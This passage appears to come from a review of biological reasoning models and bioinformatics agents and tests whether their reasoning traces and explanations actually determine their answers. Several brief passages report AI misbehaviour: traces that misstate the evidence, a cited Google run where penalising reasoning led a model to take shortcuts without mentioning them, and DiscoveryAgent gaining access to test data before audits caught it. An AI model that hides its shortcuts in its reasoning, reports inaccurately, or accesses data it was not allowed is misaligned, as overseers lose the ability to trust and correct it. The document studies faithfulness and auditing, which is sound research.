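| Evo 2 and Qwen3-4B | 97.2% | 86.3% |

The abstract of the later conference version reports an improvement from 86% to 98%, but 86% is roughly what a DNA model scores alone. Adding Evo 2 to the language model gave 11 more correct answers out of 290 than the language model alone.

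The DNA embeddings helped more in classifying variants in protein-coding sequence as harmful or harmless. Evo 2 with Qwen3-4B was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Evo 2 alone and 49.0% for Qwen3-4B alone. But this task required only a classification and, for harmful variants, a disease, so the improvement is not evidence about the reasoning traces.

### One trace, step by step

Fallahpour and colleagues illustrate BioReason with a variant of the gene PFN1. The question names the gene and its chromosome and gives a pathway in which PFN1 stands between single actin molecules and actin filaments, which help to give cells their shape. BioReason correctly answered amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles. The paper summarises the trace's ten steps as five claims:

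| Claim in the trace | Where it could come from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A C in PFN1 has changed to a G | The base change from the DNA, the gene from the question | Compare the two sequences |
| The gene's protein, profilin-1, malfunctions | Memorised text, or the DNA if the model can infer how the protein changes | Measure how well the altered protein binds actin |
| Actin filaments form and break down abnormally | The pathway in the question | Observe actin in neurons with the variant |
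| Transport along the axons of motor neurons fails | Memorised text | Track material moving along the axons |
| Motor neurons degenerate, which causes ALS | A memorised link between PFN1 and ALS | Study animals with the variant and affected families |

Only the base change has to come from the DNA. A model could generate the rest of the reasoning from the gene's name, the pathway and what it has memorised. The input contains no expression data, so no step can reflect gene activity in a patient's cells.

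Biologists have tested some of these claims. Alzforum's *Profilin Gene Is Actin' in ALS* reports an experiment on four PFN1 mutations linked to the disease. Three of the mutant proteins bound less actin than normal profilin and stunted the axons of motor neurons. The fourth, E117G, bound more actin than those three and shortened axons only slightly, by an amount that was not significant. The second claim is therefore well supported for some PFN1 variants and doubtful for another, and a trace generated from the gene's name alone would not reflect this difference. These experiments measured axon growth, so the claim about transport along axons needs separate evidence.

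### Changing the input

*When Do Biological Reasoning Models Use Their Biological Inputs?* (Fang, Fesser and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether BioReason uses the DNA by changing it and leaving the question the same. The study used retrained versions of BioReason because the original trained models had not been released. Shuffling the DNA changed 7% of the answers but left accuracy at 84.7%. When the researchers paired the DNA from one case with conflicting gene and pathway text from another, the answer matched the text 97.9% of the time.

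The dataset is partly responsible. For 1,284 of the 1,449 questions, the text is always paired with the same disease, so a model can answer without the DNA. Even on the other 165, a linear probe on Evo 2's embeddings was right only 73.6% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a predictor that used only the text. On the 98 of those questions that involve the gene PRNP, the probe reached 85.5%. BioReason apparently left some useful information in the embeddings unused.

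BioReason's traces were also mostly wrong about the DNA. The first step of a trace normally names the base change. In all 145 test responses after reinforcement learning, BioReason wrote that a T had changed to a C, and it wrote the same when the team shuffled the DNA. This was correct for eight of the 111 single-letter substitutions (7.2%), compared with the 8.3% expected from picking one of the twelve possible substitutions at random. Because the statement is the same in every trace, it also can't explain why the model gives different diseases for different questions.

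Fang and colleagues ran a similar test on C2S-Scale, the large version of Cell2Sentence. When they removed the genes that most distinguished each cell type, accuracy fell from 44.6% to 12.7%. Removing the same number of other genes with similar expression left accuracy at 44.6%. But when they asked the model to justify its labels, 63% to 85% of the genes it cited were ribosomal protein genes, which nearly every cell needs. The first five genes it cited were more relevant, but the full justification poorly reflected what had determined the label. Asking for a justification also lowered accuracy, from 45% to 41%.

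Some models of this kind do use their biological input. In CellWhisperer, for example, the expression data outweighed a conflicting gene list in 96.1% of cases.

### Removing a step or inserting a false one

Changing the input shows whether the answer depends on the data, but researchers have to change the written reasoning to find out whether the answer depends on that too. They can stop the model just before it answers, edit the reasoning and let it continue.

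In the PFN1 example, researchers could replace the claim that profilin-1 malfunctions with a statement that the variant leaves the protein unchanged. If the model still answers ALS, its answer probably doesn't depend on that claim. If the answer changes, the model uses the text, although it may also use information that the trace leaves out. The researchers would also need to reword the claim without changing its meaning, to check whether any edit would change the answer.

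Deleting a step is a weaker test because the model might still infer ALS from the remaining steps, just as removing one attention head may have no effect if another carries the same information. The question also still names PFN1, which may be enough for the model to answer ALS.

In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues changed the inputs and compared the traces with the answers, but did not edit the traces. Apparently no one has yet tested BioReason or rBio by deleting or falsifying steps in their traces.

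Indirect evidence comes from BioReason-Pro, a 2026 successor to BioReason that predicts what proteins do. The team gave it protein-family annotations from one protein and the rest of its input from another. In 23 of 53 such cases, the model's reasoning trace described in its own words a function suggested by the family annotations, but the final answer left that function out, so the answer did not follow from the written reasoning.

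### A reward for the right answer

The way researchers trained BioReason helps to explain why its steps can be wrong when its answers are right. After training on Claude's traces, Fallahpour and colleagues improved some versions with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to a question and a fixed rule scores them. A response earns 2 points for naming the right disease and up to 1.75 for a short answer and correct formatting. Training then compares each score $r_i$ with the others in its group of $G$ responses,

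$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely.

Suppose the model gives four well-formatted responses, two of which name the right disease. The scores are 3.75, 3.75, 1.75 and 1.75, with a mean of 2.75 and a standard deviation of 1, so the two right answers get +1 and the two wrong ones get −1. If one of the right answers follows a reasoning trace that states a false base change, it still gets +1, and training makes the false statement more likely along with the answer.

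*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in science, describes BioReason's training as a way to ensure that it understands the biophysics and doesn't merely memorise patterns. The reward doesn't ensure this, because no part of it checks the content of the trace. In the retrained versions, the stated base change varied somewhat with the sequence before reinforcement learning. Afterwards it was the same in every response, even though accuracy on the disease question rose from 82.3% to 84.7%. Across 42 retrained versions, Fang and colleagues found no consistent link between higher accuracy and a larger contribution from the DNA.

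Reinforcement learning can still make a model more useful. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training on worked examples improved performance on familiar kinds of data but hurt it on unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning recovered the loss if the model already handled biological language well. However, these findings concern the models' answers, and a model can generalise better without describing its reasons more accurately.

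### rBio and rewards from a biological model

rBio, from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, answers questions such as whether knocking down the gene AARS in HepG2 liver cancer cells is likely to change the expression of ATAD2B. It receives the names of the genes and the cell line but no expression data, so its traces can't report anything about a measured cell.

In *rbio1*, Istrate, Milletari and colleagues (2025) trained rBio from a small version of Qwen2.5. When a CRISPRi screen has already tested a question, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. Because experiments are slow and expensive, the team also used a predictor in place of experimental results. The reward is then the probability that the predictor assigns to the model's answer. If the predictor gives a 0.8 probability that ATAD2B responds, "yes" gets 0.8 and "no" gets 0.2. This still rewards the answer rather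 than the reasoning, and when the predictor is wrong, training favours the wrong answer.

In the main test, the predictor was a small neural network trained on screens of three cell lines, and it supplied the rewards for a fourth. rBio did about as well with these rewards as with rewards from real experiments, and it found more of the genes that truly respond. It also beat the original Qwen model and GEARS. The paper's claim that this approach needs no experimental data holds only for the fourth cell line, because the predictor was trained on experiments on the other three.

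One version of the predictor represented each gene by an arbitrary code with no information about its function, and rBio still performed comparably. The predictor may therefore have learned mainly which genes respond to many knock-downs, the same pattern that let variance outperform attention in Kendiukhov's tests. If so, rBio could receive high rewards for reproducing that pattern while writing a reasoning trace that describes a specific mechanism.

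The team also trained rBio with TranscriptFormer, a single-cell foundation model. Biohub, which developed rBio, says in *Reasoning with cells* that the training questions asked whether two genes were likely to be co-expressed. VentureBeat reports that what rBio learned carried over to questions about perturbations. This transfer is useful for prediction, but a reward based on co-expression can't teach the model which gene acts on which.

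Related models are trained differently. *SynthPert* (2025) trains a language model on synthetic reasoning traces about perturbations. *CellDuality* uses a self-supervised reward, on the grounds that most biological outcomes can't be verified.

### Rewards for the reasoning itself

Istrate and colleagues also tried rewarding the text of the trace. One reward measures the overlap between the trace's statements about genes and their Gene Ontology descriptions. Another measures the fraction of a gene's ontology keywords that appear in the trace, so a trace with three of five keywords scores 0.6. These rewards encourage true statements about genes, but a trace can score well even if its answer doesn't depend on any of those statements.

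A third reward increases with the probability the model assigns to the ontology's own text. The paper's formula for this reward doesn't include the generated trace, so as written it can't distinguish good reasoning from bad. The team combined this ontology reward with experimental results and predictions. The combination worked better when the ontology stage came first, and adding that stage afterwards lowered performance.

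Training on the text of a trace can also make it less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a general language model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts dropped by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the drop does not show that it took fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

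rBio's ontology rewards encourage certain text instead of penalising it, and nobody has shown that they had a similar effect. But the risk is similar, since a model can learn to mention the right biological process without using it. Comparing traces with expert opinion wouldn't detect this. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026), for instance, introduces a benchmark that scores biological reasoning against expert rubrics. Such a score can show that the biology is right, but not that it led to the answer.

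Even teaching a model to get a reasoning step right doesn't make its answer depend on that step. Fang and colleagues replaced BioReason's training traces with a short statement of the changed bases, followed by the disease. The model then named the changed bases correctly for 67.1% of test questions with the real DNA and 12.2% with shuffled DNA, but shuffling lowered its disease accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Most of the test DNA had also appeared in training. On new DNA, the model named the bases correctly 14.8% of the time, compared with 11.1% for always guessing the most common change.

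Fang and colleagues suggest rewarding models for responding correctly when the biological input changes. For example, a trainer could pair two variants that have identical question text but cause different diseases, and reward the model only if it gets both right. Suppose 90% of the variants with that text cause the same disease. A model that ignores the DNA and always names that disease would get 90% of the possible reward if each answer were scored separately, but none if they were scored in these pairs. The model would have to use the DNA to get the paired reward, although its written steps could still be false.

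## Agents that annotate cells and gene sets and explain their steps

Agents, unlike BioReason and rBio, can run programs and query databases as they work, which leaves records that others can check. scAgent does this to label cells, and GeneAgent does it to name what a group of genes has in common.

### How scAgent labels a cell

*scAgent* (2025), by Mao, Mi and colleagues, describes an agent with a planner, tools and a memory. The planner is DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose language model that reads the user's request and chooses which tools to run. The main tool is scGPT. The team kept scGPT's original weights fixed and trained small sets of additional weights, called plugins, for more than 30 tissues. The memory stores training data, embeddings of cells whose types are known, and a history of requests and tool calls.

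One example in the agent's prompts is a cell from human bone marrow. With the team's description of the system, a reader can follow it from request to reply:

1. The user uploads the cell's expression data, mentions bone marrow and asks for the cell type. The planner converts this into a short record with the kind of request, the tissue and the file name.
2. scGPT computes two embeddings of the cell, one with its original weights and one with the bone marrow plugin.
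3. scAgent compares both embeddings with those in its memory. It retrieves the ten nearest cells and the distances to the centres of the known cell types.
4. If the distances are clear, a classifier on top of scGPT picks the label. If not, the language model receives the distances and decides whether the cell belongs to a new type.
5. The language model writes the reply, which in the example is that the cell is probably an activated CD4-positive, alpha-beta T cell.

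Mao and colleagues contradict themselves about step 4. In one passage, they treat a cell far from all known cells as an existing type and send it straight to the classifier. Elsewhere, they take a large distance to mean that the cell may be new, which makes more sense and matches the prompts.

The prompts ask for an explanation only when the language model makes the decision in step 4. In a worked example, the explanation is that the cell is new because the average distance to its ten nearest cells, 27.876, exceeds a threshold of 25, although its nearest neighbours in the second set of embeddings are all T cells. In step 5, the language model receives only the user's request and the final label, so it could not base any reason on the distances. The sample reply gives no reason.

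### Which records people can replay

scAgent's work leaves three kinds of record, which differ in how much they can prove:

| Record | Contents for the bone marrow cell | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of tool calls | The model, plugin and data file used, in order | Run the same calls again with the same versions |
| Evidence returned | The nearest cells, their types and their distances | Recompute the distances and check the neighbours' labels |
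| Narrative | The explanation of a decision about a new type, and the reply to the user | Compare it with the evidence, then change the evidence and see whether the decision changes |

To replay the tool calls, researchers need the exact versions of everything involved, but scAgent changes as people use it. When a user contributes cells of a new type, scAgent adds them to its memory and retrains the plugin, so the same request might return different neighbours a month later. Commercial language models change too. *CellTypeAgent* checks a language model's proposed cell types against a database. Its paper reports scores for an earlier tool that differ from those originally published, and attributes the difference to updates to GPT-4.

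Many agents fall short on this point. Pham and Hy (2026) reviewed 109 agents and related systems in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*. They count a computation as replayable only if the developers report enough about the inputs, settings, software and intermediate results for someone to reconstruct it. They found that replayability has advanced more slowly than planning and tool use.

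A successful replay can also reproduce a mistake. If the user names the wrong tissue, scAgent loads the wrong plugin, and every later step can run without raising an error. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* warns that an agent may carry an unsuitable choice through several stages of an analysis. A biologist who reads the log can spot the wrong tissue in the first entry.

The narrative is the hardest record to verify. An explanation may correctly cite a distance of 27.876 even if something else determined the language model's answer. Researchers could test this by intervention, as with BioReason's reasoning traces. For example, they could lower the distance to 20, leave the rest of the evidence unchanged and see whether the model still labels the cell as new.

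Mao and colleagues tested only scAgent's labels. Its F1, averaged over 162 cell types, was 89.3%, nearly seven percentage points ahead of the next best method. On kidney tumour data, it detected unfamiliar cells with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 10.1% for a method that uses a predefined cutoff. The paper doesn't report how well a simple cutoff works on the same distances that the language model receives. If the rule "new if the average distance exceeds 25" did equally well, the model's written reasoning would add nothing to the decision.

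### How GeneAgent checks its claims

Many experiments produce a list of genes, such as those more active in a tumour, and biologists want to know what the genes do together. GPT-4 can suggest a name for the shared process, but it may invent functions. In *GeneAgent* (2025), Wang, Jin and colleagues added database checks to GPT-4 to catch such errors.

GPT-4 first proposes a name for the gene set and writes several paragraphs about the genes. GeneAgent breaks this text into claims, for instance that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes take part in a certain signalling pathway. It looks up the genes in 18 databases and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted. Then it revises the name, checks the revised text again and writes a final version.

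Wang and colleagues tested GeneAgent on 1,106 gene sets with known names. Of these, 1,000 came from the Gene Ontology, 50 from a study of proteins in cancer (NeST) and 56 from a collection called MSigDB. To stop GeneAgent from looking up the answers, they removed a tool called g:Profiler for the Gene Ontology sets and one MSigDB database for the MSigDB sets.

The main baseline was the same version of GPT-4 without the checks. A text encoder was used to measure how similar each generated name was to the correct one. The checks raised the average similarity from 0.689 to 0.705 on the Gene Ontology sets, from 0.708 to 0.761 on NeST and from 0.722 to 0.736 on MSigDB. The gains were small, but GeneAgent produced 170 names with a similarity above 0.9, compared with 104 for GPT-4. Its names were also closer to the correct ones than the top result of a conventional enrichment analysis, which looks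 for known functions that are unusually common in a gene set.

A second comparison used SPINDOCTOR, an earlier method that gives a language model summaries of the genes and has it list their shared functions. When GeneAgent's verification reports replaced the summaries, 80.7% of the listed functions exactly matched a significant result of enrichment analysis. The figure was 68.8% with SPINDOCTOR's ontology-based summaries and 56.0% with no summaries. This comparison favours GeneAgent because the reference results came from g:Profiler, which GeneAgent could still consult for these gene sets, so its reports may have contained some of the answers.

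### What the reviewers checked

GeneAgent made 15,903 claims about the gene sets. It marked 84% as supported, 1% as partially supported and 8% as refuted, and reached no clear decision on nearly all the rest. At least one claim lacked support in 794 gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of those sets. The checks therefore seem to affect the answer, which makes them more useful than a justification written after the answer is final.

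Human reviewers examined 132 of the claims, from ten NeST gene sets, and judged 92% of GeneAgent's decisions correct. They checked whether each decision followed from the evidence the databases had returned, not whether the claim was true. The 92% may not apply to the other claims, because GeneAgent refuted 21% of the claims in this sample but only 8% overall.

Other agents have the same limit. *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG* (2026) reports a "faithfulness" score for its explanations, but notes that the score measures consistency with the retrieved evidence, not biological correctness. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation identifies what changed the model's output.

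Wang and colleagues also applied GeneAgent to seven gene sets from mouse melanoma cells and asked two experts to compare its output with GPT-4's. The experts found GeneAgent's answers more relevant and comprehensive overall, but they were satisfied with neither answer for one set. GeneAgent had named that set "cytosolic ribosome", although the name covered only 13 of the set's 49 genes.

GeneAgent's name matched the reference exactly for two of the seven sets. One of these names, "Bacterial invasion of epithelial cells", is a pathway name in KEGG, one of the databases GeneAgent searches, so the match may only show that the lookup worked. The name is also not very informative about melanoma, since nothing in the experiment suggests that bacteria were invading the cells. The reference name for another set, made up mostly of ribosomal genes, was "Coronavirus disease 2019". GeneAgent's name for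 that set was better because it mentioned ribosomes and protein synthesis.

### Why database checks favour known biology

A database can support a claim only if someone has already recorded the evidence. Suppose 18 of the 30 genes in a set work together in a process nobody has described, and the other 12 are known to shape the cell's skeleton. GPT-4 might correctly guess that most of the genes share an unknown role. The databases contain nothing to support this, so the agent could replace the guess with "cytoskeleton organisation", which is well supported for the 12 genes but wrong for most of the set.

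Wang and colleagues saw a version of this problem in some of GeneAgent's worst results. It had either rejected a correct name because its databases were too limited or accepted a wrong name after consulting an unsuitable database.

These checks are therefore best at catching false statements about well-studied genes, and they share text embeddings' bias against obscure ones. Showing how much research exists on each gene can partly remedy this. An agent described in *Agentic AI uncovers conserved cross-tissue protein co-abundance programs inaccessible to single-dataset analysis* (2026) retrieves each gene's publication count along with its annotations. If the count is low, evidence may be missing only because nobody has looked for it.

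### EpiAgent and CellVerse

Dip and colleagues present scAgent, CellVerse, Teddy and EpiAgent as agentic systems that combine trained models with reasoning, but at least two of the four don't fit that description.

Despite its name, EpiAgent is a "foundation model for single-cell epigenomics" (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), not an agent. According to the survey *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing*, they trained it on more than five million cells, using measurements of which stretches of DNA are open to regulatory proteins. It ranks these stretches much as Geneformer ranks genes, then processes the list with a transformer. It therefore needs the same kinds of explanation as Geneformer and scGPT, and it produces no log of tool calls to examine.

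*CellVerse* is a benchmark, as Dip and colleagues say elsewhere in their survey. To build it, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) turned single-cell data into multiple-choice questions, which they then gave to 14 language models. On RNA data with 18 types of brain cell, the best model was right 42.4% of the time. Guessing would score about 6%, so the models had learned something about cell types. On two sets of blood cells measured with other techniques, the best scores were 61.4% and 29.3%.

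On drugs and perturbations, they showed almost no sign of knowing anything. The last column of this table follows from the detailed results that Zhang and colleagues published:

| Question | Best accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cell sensitive or resistant to the drug erlotinib? | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Does perturbing one gene significantly change another? | 76.7% | 76.7% |
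| Does the other gene's expression go up or down? | 63.0% | 63.0% |

Two of the models that tied for first on the second question answered "No" every time. A model could give a plausible account of the two genes with each "No" and still rank among the best on accuracy.

Three Cell2Sentence models scored zero on every task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they overfitted to their training data. But guessing would have scored above zero, so the models may instead have failed to answer in the required format. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist, so the scores don't describe what current models can do.

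Access to tools doesn't guarantee better labels either. *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery* found that agents all carried out analyses well but differed widely in how accurately they labelled cells. A human expert using the conventional program CellTypist did best, and the agent STELLA came close. Three other agents did worse than GPT-4o, which simply wrote code to classify the cells. An error-free log from an agent is therefore weak evidence that its labels are right.

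### Scientists who audited an agent's work

The best evidence that an agent's records help people comes from *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), in which Queen, Ciucă and colleagues tested whether scientists could find mistakes in automated research. DiscoveryAgent plans and runs analyses, and saves every action, program and result. Separate audit agents can trace a claim to the analysis behind it, rerun that analysis, or return to an earlier point in the project.

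Queen and colleagues planted false claims in the records, and an audit agent identified them with an F1 of 96.5%. Scientists who worked with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the work by hand. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, because they conflict with records that are otherwise sound. A mistaken assumption that runs through a whole project would not create that conflict, and an audit agent might make the same assumption because it is also a language model.

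However, the audits also showed that DiscoveryAgent had gained access to the test data while developing a predictive model. The team found the round in which this happened, restored an earlier version, blocked the access and reran the affected work. A written summary of the results could easily have left out this problem.

In one case study, a computational biologist used DiscoveryAgent to analyse experiments that perturbed genes in CD4 T cells. They identified "relay genes", which respond to many other genes and affect many others when perturbed. These genes overlapped more than expected with genes linked to autoimmune disease. The perturbations give causal evidence about gene activity in the cells, but the link with disease is only an association. The case shows what an agent can add with the right data, although the agent didn't explain a foundation model.

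### Opening the model that the agent calls

When scAgent calls scGPT, scAgent's log records the input and output. If a bone marrow cell's embedding lies close to those of known T cells, the tool calls and list of neighbours could look the same whether scGPT relied on T cell genes or on a technical artifact from the laboratory. scAgent's account could therefore describe its own procedure faithfully without showing which genes led scGPT to place the cell near them.

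An agent could investigate this if its developers gave it suitable tools. For example, it could delete genes from the input and rerun scGPT, or run layer-wise relevance propagation on the classifier's score. Its log would then contain evidence about scGPT itself, and other researchers could repeat the test.

*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (2026) describes two agents that study a single-cell transformer. One agent designs and runs experiments on the model's embeddings, and the other reviews the results and proposes new hypotheses. They tested 183 hypotheses over 63 rounds. They dropped a line of enquiry after two negative results in a row, and a positive finding had to beat at least one control with shuffled data.

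The agents' logs include the failed tests, which matters when a program can test hypotheses this quickly. If all 183 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing its test, about nine would pass, and a reader who saw only those nine couldn't tell that they had passed by chance. But like probes, these analyses of embeddings can find information that the model never uses.
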